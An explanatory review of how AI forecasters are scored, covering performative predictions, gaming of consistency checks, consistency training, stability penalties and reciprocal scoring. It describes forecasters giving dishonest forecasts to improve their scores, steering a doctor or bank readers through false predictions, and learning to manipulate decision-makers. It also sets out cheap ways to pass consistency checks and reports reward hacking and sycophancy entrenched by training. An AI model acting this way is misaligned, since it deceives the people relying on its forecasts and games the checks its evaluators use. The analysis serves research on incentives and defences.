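Proper scores assume that a forecast doesn't affect what it predicts. Researchers call a forecast that does affect it performative. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast worries them, so the true chance depends on the published one, p:

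true chance = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast that a bank run has probability p is honest if the true chance of a run is p after the forecast is published. This happens at 10%, 60% and 90%, where the expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09 (lower is better). The AI can get a better expected score, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, because the announcement raises the true chance to 94.6%. The forecast with the best expected score is therefore dishonest, and publishing it would probably ruin the bank.

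When a forecast can influence the outcome, proper scores favor outcomes that are easy to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score fails to make honesty the best strategy in some of these cases. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a forecast between 0 and 1 with the best expected score is almost never honest. For yes-or-no questions on which the forecast has limited influence, they design scores that make the best report nearly honest, but they prove that this is impossible for questions with three or more outcomes.

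When a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, it can help to make a separate forecast for each way people might respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a hypothetical government that imposes social distancing if a forecast says that many Covid cases are likely, and the distancing then prevents those cases. No single forecast of case numbers can be right, because predicting many cases leads to distancing and predicting few does not. But a forecaster can correctly say that cases will be high without distancing and low with it.

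However, a forecaster can gain by lying if someone uses its conditional forecasts to choose what to do. Suppose one treatment cures 50% of patients and another cures 25%. If the forecaster reports both rates honestly, the doctor chooses the first treatment, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it says the first treatment cures only 20%, the doctor chooses the second, and its expected score improves to 0.1875 (lower is better). The false forecast is never scored because the doctor doesn't use the first treatment.

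*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes asking two forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's, much as in the contest lottery. Steering the doctor towards a more predictable treatment then gives no advantage, because it helps both forecasters equally. If the doctor also acts on the more favorable forecast for each treatment, an honest rival can forecast 50% for the first treatment, get it chosen and beat the forecaster who said 20%.

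Hudson proves that this works when the forecasters have the same information. In a small simulated environment, it prevented models from learning to manipulate a decision-maker and stopped a model that had already learned to do so. But Hudson built the incentive to manipulate directly into the training, so the experiment supports the remedy but provides little evidence about whether ordinary training would produce the problem. The theoretical risk is well established, but its practical importance for AI forecasters is not yet known. An evaluator can avoid the risk in a test by keeping the forecasts private until the questions resolve, but that isn't possible when clients need to use the forecasts.

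### Gaming that nobody intends

Landgraf set out to win a contest, but a developer who only wants an accurate model can end up with similar distortions. Suppose a developer tests 50 equally good versions of a forecaster, and luck moves each one's Brier score independently, with a standard error of 0.01. The version with the best score will look about 0.022 better than it is. That is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025. If the questions depend on one election, the developer may well choose a version that was overconfident in the party that won. Testing the chosen version on new questions would reveal most of the exaggeration.

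Training can also introduce these problems. Turtel and colleagues rewarded each of a model's eight answers relative to the group's average, which keeps honesty optimal for the same reason as the contest lottery. Rewarding only the best answer would have created a winner-take-all contest, and the model would probably have learned to give extreme forecasts. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on who won an election may use that knowledge on a later training question about who will win the primaries. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but then the model trains mostly on short-range forecasts.

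Training on past events gives a model no direct reward for influencing outcomes, since its answers can't change what has already happened. Hudson suggests that a model could still end up influencing outcomes if developers keep whichever versions score best in live use, or if it learns to search for the forecast with the best expected score.

A forecast can make itself come true even when the forecaster isn't optimized for accuracy. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choices. When the AI always predicted two boxes, people adapted to it and its accuracy rose. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. Better incentives for honesty wouldn't have prevented the increase, because the AI wasn't responding to any incentive.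 To detect this effect, an evaluator would have to compare these people with others who never saw the predictions.

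## How can a forecaster game a consistency score?

A forecaster can get a perfect consistency score by treating every event as a coin toss, or by imagining one future and answering every question as if that future were certain. Neither strategy requires any knowledge of the world. An evaluator would probably notice a forecaster built this way, so the more serious risk is that training for consistency unintentionally pushes a model towards such answers.

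### Cheap ways to pass the ten checks

The simplest strategy is to answer 50% to every question. This fails only three of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used, But, Cond and CondCond, which are the three whose arbitrage scores tracked accuracy best on the news questions. It fails But because the chance of rain on at least one day of the weekend should equal the chance of rain on Saturday plus the chance of rain on Sunday only. The forecaster answers 50% to all three, but the last two add up to 100%.

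But a forecaster that never reads the questions can fail three checks and still avoid a bad overall score. Under the arbitrage metric, a bettor could guarantee a profit against it of about 0.17 on each But set, 0.07 on each Cond set and 0.19 on each CondCond set, and nothing on the other seven checks. The average is about 0.042. In the tests by Paleka and colleagues, o1-mini did worse, averaging about 0.06.

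A forecaster that answers 0% to everything passes nine checks and fails only Negation. But the guaranteed profit on Negation is then infinite, so this strategy works only if the evaluator counts passes instead of averaging profits.

A forecaster that reads the wording can pass all ten checks by treating every event as a separate coin toss. It gives 50% to a plain question and to its opposite, 25% to two events both happening, 75% to at least one of them happening, 25% to the second happening without the first, and 12.5% to three events all happening. When a question includes a condition, it ignores the condition and answers 50%.

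A forecaster can also pass consistency checks by imagining a single future, then answering 100% to whatever happens in it and 0% to everything else. This is an extreme version of betting a whole season of questions on one election result. The answers pass every check because any possible future is logically consistent. The imagined future can simply be one in which nothing unusual happens.

The table gives each strategy's expected Brier score on a set of unrelated questions if 30% of the events happen.

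| Strategy | Checks passed | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to everything | 7 | 0.25 |
| 0% to everything | 9 | 0.30 |
| Every event is a coin toss | 10 | 0.25 |
| One future, in which none of the events happens | 10 | 0.30 |
| One future, picked at random | 10 | 0.50 |

The strategy with the worst accuracy has a perfect consistency score.

### How hard is it to be consistently wrong?

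FutureSearch argues that a consistent but wrong view of the world "takes effort" to produce, because each forecast has to be defensible on its own and all of them have to be wrong in a coordinated way. It concedes that an agent answering 50% to everything would be perfectly consistent and useless, so its argument applies only to agents whose individual forecasts are reasonable. It says frontier agents meet this condition.

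This is a good argument about agents that nobody has trained for consistency. If an agent researches each question separately and makes unrelated mistakes, those mistakes will usually conflict. But the condition that each forecast be reasonable concerns accuracy, and most of developers' evidence that frontier agents meet it comes from scoring those agents on resolved questions. Developers have much less evidence for questions about 2035.

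An agent can also make coordinated mistakes without trying, because related forecasts often depend on one assumption. Suppose an agent puts the chance of a recession at 60% when the evidence supports 20%. It also forecasts whether unemployment will rise, the central bank will cut rates and share prices will fall, each of which has an 80% chance in a recession and a 20% chance otherwise. The agent will give each one 56% instead of 32%. Every forecast is defensible, and no two conflict. But the mistake adds 0.058 to the expected Brier score on each of the three questions, far more than the gaps between most of the top agents on FutureSearch's benchmark.

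Training for consistency would weaken the argument further, because it rewards coordinated answers. A developer who rewarded an agent for needing few changes from FutureSearch's reviewing model would be partly rewarding it for predicting that model's judgments. An agent rewarded for logical consistency alone could do equally well by learning about the world or by learning the coin-toss strategy, which is much easier. Paleka and colleagues similarly warn that a model trained on their metrics could learn to score well without forecasting better.

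### Searching for truth with consistency alone

Researchers ran into both cheap strategies when they tried to use consistency to find out what a language model has learned about the truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. It takes a question such as whether cats are mammals and writes one version answered "yes" and another answered "no". The model processes both, and a small formula called a probe turns its internal activations into a probability that each version is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize

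(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ is the probability for the "yes" version and p⁻ is the probability for the "no" version. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, this term would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything, so Burns and colleagues added the second, which is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero.

The second term rules out the all-50% strategy but allows the single-future strategy. Any list of definite yes and no answers gives a total of zero, whether or not the answers are true. For 20 questions there are over a million such lists, and only one is entirely correct.

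The method still worked moderately well, averaging 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. Burns and colleagues expected it to work because they thought few features other than truth would satisfy the constraints.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies the consistency conditions equally well. They then showed that this matters in practice. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie-review prompts, the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many probes instead separated the two words perfectly. In a more realistic experiment, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned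 to predict what Alice thought.

The proof shows that the constraints don't prevent a probe from learning the wrong feature, not that it will learn one. Which feature it learns depends on which is most prominent in the model's activations. For a forecaster, the most prominent feature could easily be what most commentators expect instead of what is likely to happen.

### Rewarding the most common answer

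Developers can also train the whole model to agree with itself by having it answer the same problem many times and rewarding every attempt that matches the most common answer. If 45% of the attempts are right and no wrong answer is as common, this teaches the model to give the right answer more often. If 35% are right but 40% share one wrong answer, the model learns to give that wrong answer more often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward, the probability of the answer the model initially favored rises towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

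If a model is rewarded for matching the majority vote among its own answers, it would receive the full reward by answering 0 to every problem. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from a mathematics competition. Agreement among the model's answers rose much faster with majority-vote rewards than with rewards for correct answers, but the extra agreement did not improve accuracy. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a pattern in which accuracy improves at first and then collapses as the model learns to exploit its own votes.

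Such training sometimes works. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that Qwen models, whose earlier training had included a lot of mathematics, could improve at mathematics and science using rewards computed from their own outputs. Llama models could not, though one could after the researchers trained it on worked examples with explicit reasoning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) proposes judging the rewards over a whole batch of problems, by whether their errors share a component. If wrong votes on different problems push the model in unrelated directions, they should largely cancel. A forecaster's errors seem less likely to cancel, because a model that overestimates how often dramatic events happen will make the same mistake on many questions.

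### Labels that predict each other

The best results so far come from a method that uses more than logic. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximization, or ICM. It starts with unlabeled statements and searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

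To measure mutual predictability, ICM hides one label at a time, gives a pretrained model all the others, and calculates the probability the model assigns to the hidden one. The constant α sets the weight of this measure.

Suppose two of the statements are that honesty is more harmless than lying, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. It is logically consistent to label both true or both false. The pretrained model assigns a higher probability to labeling both true because that fits what it has learned about harmlessness. ICM can therefore choose between sets of labels that contrast-consistent search can't distinguish.

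The table shows accuracy after training Llama models on ICM's labels or on labels the researchers supplied, with contrast-consistent search for comparison.

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Checking solutions to math problems | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% | 53.0% |

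Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as one trained with human labels, although another AI judge, built on Claude 4 Opus, assigned the scores.

ICM did no better than guessing when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, since nothing in the pretrained model connects good poetry with the sun. On the helpfulness task, removing the penalty for contradictions almost always led ICM to give every example the same label, which is equivalent to answering 50% to every question. In another test, people judged which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels never contradicted each other but were right only 60% of the time, while ICM reached about 80%.

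*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for ICM's success by showing that such methods work when the pretrained model already closely approximates whatever produces the correct answers. That is plausible for common misconceptions, which people discuss at length in training text, but less plausible for next year's elections. ICM's results are therefore weak evidence that the same approach would produce accurate forecasts.

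*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested related methods on harder data. It didn't test ICM, but included a method that needs less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels. When the prompts for math problems said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the prompts asked whether political statements were true, nearly all methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics.

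Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures only because they had the correct labels. A developer who uses such a method because there are no labels might not notice that it has failed.

### Faults that consistency training reinforces

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train for consistency much more widely. They say many faults of language models are invisible in any single answer. For example, if a model changes its answer to suit the user's opinion, each answer may look fine on its own. They propose scoring related answers together, and argue that it is often easier to specify how answers should relate to each other than what each answer should be.

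Pres and colleagues warn that a model could satisfy a consistency measure with unhelpful answers, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. Rather than rewarding consistency alone, they suggest also rewarding helpful and specific answers, or limiting how much training can change the model. One of their examples, training a model to predict how often it will be right, requires correct answers to compare against.

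In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open-weight models one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task) in 63% of runs, but reduced sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer to a math problem) in only 25%.

Their explanation for the difference is that the models cheated on tests in many different ways but flattered users in much the same way every time, so training them to agree with themselves reinforced the flattery. This explanation fits, but part of the drop in reward hacking came simply from training the models on their own answers. That training reduced reward hacking even without selecting for consistency, and it did not increase sycophancy. The increase in sycophancy from consistency training was also concentrated in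 models that had not had the usual training to follow instructions. Among the Llama models, it averaged about 20 percentage points in those and almost nothing in the instruction-trained versions.

A forecaster's faults probably differ in the same way. Consistency training should reduce a tendency to say yes to any question, like Kev's, because it produces contradictions. Expecting that nothing will change produces no contradictions, so the training would leave that tendency unchanged or strengthen it.

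### Defenses

Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing checks at random for each question, so that a model can't prepare for a particular one. This works well against the all-50% strategy. If an evaluator draws three of the ten checks, the strategy passes all three 29% of the time, and it would almost never pass every check drawn across ten questions. Random draws don't catch the coin-toss and single-future strategies, which pass all ten checks.

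They also suggest having a second model write checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. This adversary could catch the coin-toss strategy with a question about each of three candidates in an election. The forecaster would give each one 50%, for a total of 150%. The adversary would need supervision, because rewarding it for each failure would also encourage bad checks. Even a perfect adversary couldn't catch a forecaster that bases every answer on a single imagined future, because those answers wouldn't contradict each other.

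Asking an agent each question in a separate session helps only if the evaluator also clears any notes or memory the agent keeps between sessions. Even then, the agent can stay consistent by applying the same rule every time, such as assuming that nothing will change.

Testing a model on checks that its developers left out of training can reveal whether it learned only to satisfy the checks it was trained on. ArbitrageForecaster failed such a test, since its gains didn't reliably extend to other checks. A model that passes has learned something more general, but that could be the single-future strategy.

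Only questions that resolve can expose a forecaster that is coherent but wrong. If it answers according to a randomly imagined future, it has a 50% chance of being right about any one question but less than a 0.1% chance of being right about all ten of a set of unrelated questions. Yuan and colleagues use this defense in training. They calculate the Brier score on the original questions, whose outcomes they know, and penalize inconsistency across both the original and generated questions. Each group of generated questions is logically related to an original one, so a model can't give lazy answers to the group without either contradicting its answer to the original question or making that answer less accurate. A third penalty discourages large changes to the initial forecasts, and so also discourages answering 50% to everything.

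This protection is weaker when the questions that resolve differ from the ones that matter. Canavan and colleagues combined a consistency objective with correct answers to an easy task (comparing the sizes of numbers) and found that this didn't reliably solve the problems on harder tasks. Forecasting has a similar gap, because the questions that resolve soon are mostly about the near future. A question usually shows when it will resolve, so a model could learn to research this year's events carefully and assume that nothing changes after that.

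Logical links between near and distant questions only partly constrain the distant forecasts. If a model gives an event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and the evidence supports that, consistency requires only that its forecast for the end of 2035 be at least 10%.

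## Can one score reward both and still favour honest forecasts?

One score can reward both accuracy and consistency without discouraging honesty, as long as the consistency it rewards is coherence. If a forecaster's beliefs are coherent, its honest forecasts incur no penalty for incoherence, so they still get the best expected score. But a penalty for changing a forecast, or for disagreeing with other forecasters, gives that forecaster a reason to report something it doesn't believe.

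### Penalizing incoherence

Suppose a forecaster answers several related questions, and an evaluator gives the whole set one score, where lower is better:

total = sum of squared errors + λ × incoherence

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much incoherence matters. The incoherence term is never negative, and it is zero whenever a single probability distribution fits all the forecasts. Because the Brier score is proper, a forecaster minimises its expected squared error by reporting its beliefs. If those beliefs are coherent, reporting them also makes the incoherence term zero. Any other report raises the expected error and can't lower the incoherence. Honest reporting is therefore optimal whatever the weight, and the same argument works for any strictly proper score.

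A forecaster with incoherent beliefs does have a reason to change its answers. Suppose it believes that an event has a 60% chance of happening and, when asked separately, that it has a 60% chance of not happening. If the incoherence term is the squared gap between the sum of the two forecasts and 1, the best report for each question is

(0.6 + λ) / (1 + 2λ)

This is 55% when λ is 0.5, and it approaches 50% as λ grows. The forecaster no longer reports what it believes about each question, but this is harmless because moving part of the way to the nearest coherent forecasts lowers the total squared error whatever happens. The Dutch-book profit with capped stakes has a stronger effect because it grows in proportion to the gap rather than to its square. Even a tiny gap is therefore worth closing, and in this example the best reports reach 50% once λ is 0.4.

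The penalty is riskier when only some of the questions will resolve. Suppose a model gives an event a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2027 and a 20% chance by the end of 2035. If the evaluator can score only the 2027 forecast, the model can raise the 2035 forecast to 30% and avoid the penalty without affecting its accuracy score. It will do this even if the 20% came from better research and the 30% was the mistake.

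Some consistency measures are nonzero for some coherent beliefs, and these can punish honesty. For example, an agent could improve its score on FutureSearch's measure by hiding good evidence for a surprising connection. A penalty for giving different answers to a repeated question is safe if every run uses the same evidence. But if each run does its own search and only one finds an important article, the penalty rewards ignoring it.

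### Penalizing movement

Now suppose the evaluator penalizes a forecaster for moving away from its previous forecast. If p is what the forecaster now believes and r is what it reports, it should minimize

(r − p)² + λ(r − old)²

The first term is the expected Brier score that a dishonest report costs. The sum is lowest at

r = (p + λ × old) / (1 + λ)

If the forecaster's belief rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and λ is 0.5, its best report is 0.57. If no more news arrives, its best reports on the next two days are 0.66 and 0.69. Anyone who knows about the penalty can predict these increases, so the forecast is no longer a martingale. A reader could work backwards from 0.57 to the belief of 0.7, but only by knowing λ and assuming that the forecaster ignores how today's report will affect tomorrow's penalty.

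Developers often add a similar penalty in training to keep a model close to its original version. Turtel and colleagues left it out because it would have made the model balance forecast quality against staying close to that version. Yuan and colleagues rewarded their reviser for staying close to GPT-5.1's forecasts, which presumably discouraged some justified corrections.

Companies may accept this trade because changing a forecast can force them to change their supply plans and can erode trust. Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe both problems in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, where they train models for uses such as demand forecasting on a weighted sum of error and instability. They also quote the economist William Nordhaus, who said one forecaster told him that "a more accurate but jumpy forecast would drive his customers crazy".

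In their simulation, a shopkeeper orders perishable goods three periods before selling them and can revise the order twice, at increasing cost. Two forecasters are equally accurate at every stage, but one changes its forecasts three times as much. Using the steadier forecaster raised average profit by 0.8% to 3.5%, depending on the profit margin and the ordering strategy. It made no difference to a shopkeeper who ordered only at the last moment.

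But neither of these forecasters updates rationally. On average, the steadier one misses by 4 units, then 2, then 1, always in the same direction, while the other misses by the same amounts in alternating directions. A shopkeeper who noticed either pattern could correct for it. The simulation gives a good reason to choose the steadier of two equally flawed forecasters, but it doesn't give a reason to make an honest forecaster steadier.

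The shopkeeper could instead use the honest forecast and change the order only when the expected benefit of changing it exceeds the cost. Van Belle and colleagues object that such costs are often hard to measure, and that instability, which is easy to measure, can serve as a proxy. Using this proxy is reasonable for a company that controls both the forecast and the plan. It works less well for a public forecast, because its users have different costs and no single λ suits them all.

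Smoothing can also make a noisy forecaster more accurate. In *On Forecast Stability*, Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023) took weighted averages of forecasts, which on some datasets were both steadier and more accurate than the originals. Averaging a new forecast with the previous one is equivalent to the formula above, with a weight of λ/(1 + λ) on the previous forecast. *Using dynamic loss weighting to boost improvements in forecast stability* (2024) suggests that a training penalty on instability may also help a model generalize. These gains are possible because the original models were imperfect. If a forecaster already makes the best use of its evidence, moving back towards an older forecast can only worsen its expected score.

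### Rewarding agreement or disagreement

Replacing the old forecast with a crowd's forecast turns the same formula into a reward for agreeing with the crowd. A negative λ rewards disagreement. The table shows the best report for a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% when the crowd says 50%.

| Weight on squared distance from the crowd | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
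| 0 | 70% |
| −0.25 | 77% |
| −0.5 | 90% |
| −0.6 | 100% |

A positive weight produces herding, as it does among pollsters. A developer who tries to prevent herding with a negative weight, which rewards unusual forecasts, will get exaggerated ones. Subtracting rivals' scores, as the contest lottery does, doesn't encourage exaggeration.

### Four ways to reward coherence

The simplest way to reward coherence is to ask related questions and apply a proper score to all of them. For an event and its opposite, the two squared errors add up to

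2(m − o)² + s²/2

Here o is the outcome, m is the average of the two probabilities the forecaster implied for the event, and s is the gap between the sum of its forecasts and 1. The ordinary score therefore already includes a coherence penalty of s²/2. In the rate-cut example, Ben's two answers implied a 90% and an 80% chance of a cut. His total is 2 × 0.15² + 0.1²/2 = 0.05, of which the contradiction accounts for 0.005. An evaluator who thinks this is too little can add a separate penalty. The main limitation is that all the questions have to resolve.

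Andrews proposes penalties that can be calculated without knowing outcomes, based on what economists call representation theorems. Under such a theorem, behavior obeys certain rules if and only if some definite set of beliefs or preferences could have produced it. A penalty based on such a theorem can be zero for every coherent set of beliefs, so it doesn't push a coherent forecaster towards any particular answer. For probabilities, this penalty is the Dutch-book profit.

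Two other penalties apply to choices, which matter if an agent acts on its forecasts. One tests whether the agent's spending fits any stable preferences. Suppose an agent with $10 buys 2 apples and 4 pears when apples cost $1 and pears $2. When the prices are reversed, it buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8, so the first choice implies that it prefers the first basket and the second choice implies the opposite. The contradiction disappears only if the evaluator ignores alternatives that cost 80% or more of the budget, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The other penalty tests whether an agent's bets fit one set of probabilities and one attitude to money. It could detect an agent that states coherent probabilities but bets as if it believed something else.

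Andrews recommends using these penalties for measurement and alongside other training signals, not as a goal on their own. Andrews and Sarkar add that the Dutch-book calculation gives an exact reward for a whole set of answers, and that this reward may vary less than one estimated by another model. Neither paper trains a model this way. The closest evidence is probably Yuan and colleagues' experiment, in which a consistency reward greatly reduced contradictions without a measurable loss of accuracy.

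An evaluator can also repair the forecasts first and score the result. Honesty is still optimal for a coherent forecaster, but other forecasts can now do equally well. For example, if the repair moves forecasts for an event and its opposite to the nearest coherent pair, then 80% and 40% becomes 70% and 30%, as does 90% and 50%. Both get the same score as an original forecast of 70% and 30%. This method suits a client who will receive only the repaired forecasts. It would mislead a client who uses the originals, because contradictions that the repair removes do not lower the score.

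Finally, an evaluator can publish separate scores for accuracy and coherence, which avoids choosing a weight that could decide who wins. In the rate-cut example, Ana was coherent and had a Brier score of 0.040, while Ben had a Brier score of 0.025 and a squared gap of 0.01. If the evaluator adds λ times the squared gap to the Brier score, Ana beats Ben only when λ is above 1.5, and Carla, who was coherent but wrong, beats him only when λ is above 61.5. With two scores, a client can see that Ana and Ben are close and that Carla's coherence doesn't make up for her error. Training usually needs a single number, though, so separate scores are more useful for choosing a forecaster than for training one.

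### Reciprocal scoring

A proper score can't be used on a question that will never resolve, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented if a government had adopted it. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and paying each person for being close to the other group's median. If a forecaster expects the other group to be honest and well informed, her best guess of its median should be her own estimate of the truth.

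This still rewards agreement and can still distort forecasts. In the researchers' model, a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize reports a weighted average of her own estimate and what she expects others to say. These two numbers are equal in the model because everyone has one independent clue and no shared starting opinion, but in practice they can differ. Suppose public information supports 20%, but a forecaster has found an obscure report that raises her estimate to 60%. If she expects the others to stay at 20% and weights the truth and the prize equally, she will report 40%.

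Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information internally. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. This defense is less convincing for AI agents built on the same model, because they are likely to miss the same things.

Forecasters can also agree perfectly without doing any work, for example if three of them all answer zero when asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The researchers' solution depends on everyone knowing that at least one participant will investigate properly. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes an experiment with a related method in which players quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. A control group that received a fixed payment was more truthful.

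Karger and colleagues tested their idea on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. The participants forecast ten quantities for June 30, such as the oil price and the number of new Covid cases in India. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group knew that nobody would score its forecasts. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, relative to the control group's mean, so lower is better.

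| Group | Error of best estimates | Error of full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Accuracy scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For best estimates, reciprocal scoring did about as well as accuracy scoring (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the control group. For full ranges, in which participants gave five numbers from low to high, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse (p = 0.03). But this difference is weak evidence against reciprocal scoring, because the researchers added up the squared distances from all five numbers to the outcome. A forecaster gets the best expected score on that measure by giving the same number five times, which conveys false certainty. The accuracy group's typical range was narrower on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, so the measure may have favored that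 group.

A more important limitation, Lehmann points out, is that the participants were predicting superforecasters, whom they had reason to consider much better informed than themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence for rewarding ordinary forecasters for predicting experts, but much weaker evidence for having two equally skilled groups predict each other.

A second study did use two such groups, each with about a dozen forecasters who had excellent records. In the summer of 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of Covid and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change that number. The groups ranked the policies' effects for 2020 very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 without new policies was 280,000, and about 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000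 people had died that year by late September.

Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that both groups share, so both score well if they agree on a figure that is far too low. The ranking of policies could still be right, but the groups' agreement is limited evidence for it. Both groups considered a three-week stay-at-home order the most effective single policy, although several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. The reward may also have made forecasters slightly less honest. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, seven admitted that their reports had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

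### Choosing a score for each use

A proper score with a coherence penalty is probably the best choice for forecasts that people act on one at a time. A developer may prefer a training reward that reduces noise, as the logarithmic score did for Turtel and colleagues. If changing plans is expensive, the user should account for that cost when deciding what to do and keep the forecast honest.

When forecasts will be averaged, the evaluator should score each forecaster's independent answers with a proper scoring rule. A separate coherence penalty matters less in this case, because contradictions in different directions partly cancel. The average of several coherent sets of forecasts is always coherent, and Andrews and Sarkar note that the Dutch-book profit from the averaged forecasts can't exceed the average profit from the individual sets. Any remaining contradictions can be repaired once, after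 averaging.

Turtel and colleagues suggest that models trained with different proper scores might complement each other when their forecasts are averaged, which nobody appears to have tested. A developer could test this by measuring how much each model improves the average, but shouldn't reward a model only for the average's accuracy, because that can encourage misleading individual forecasts. For example, if a model estimates a 70% probability and predicts that its only partner will report 50%, its best report under that reward is 90%, which brings the average to 70%.

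Some answers are possible but expensive to check. Lehmann notes that a proper score still rewards honesty if the evaluator checks only a random sample. For example, researchers could forecast whether ten studies will replicate, knowing that someone will repeat at least one of them. Similarly, experts should be able to check a random sample of an AI judge's verdicts. Random checks are better than reciprocal scoring whenever checking is possible, because a judge gains nothing by matching another judge's mistake.

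Questions about the next decade or beyond need a combination of methods. An evaluator can score related near-term questions for accuracy, penalize contradictions between near and distant forecasts, and use reciprocal scoring for the distant ones. Paying forecasters immediately also helps with forecasts of disasters. In Lehmann's example, a company will pay an expert at the end of the quarter for forecasting its risk of bankruptcy. The expert has an incentive to report no risk, because they won't be paid if the company fails, whatever they forecast.

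*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, also recommends adding reciprocal scores to accuracy scores for long-range questions, but acknowledges that the gains may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead. An evaluator who uses reciprocal scoring for AI should at least choose groups built on different companies' models, although the highly correlated errors of frontier judges suggest that the groups would still share many mistakes. The evaluator should also save the original forecasts so that someone can score them for accuracy if the questions resolve.
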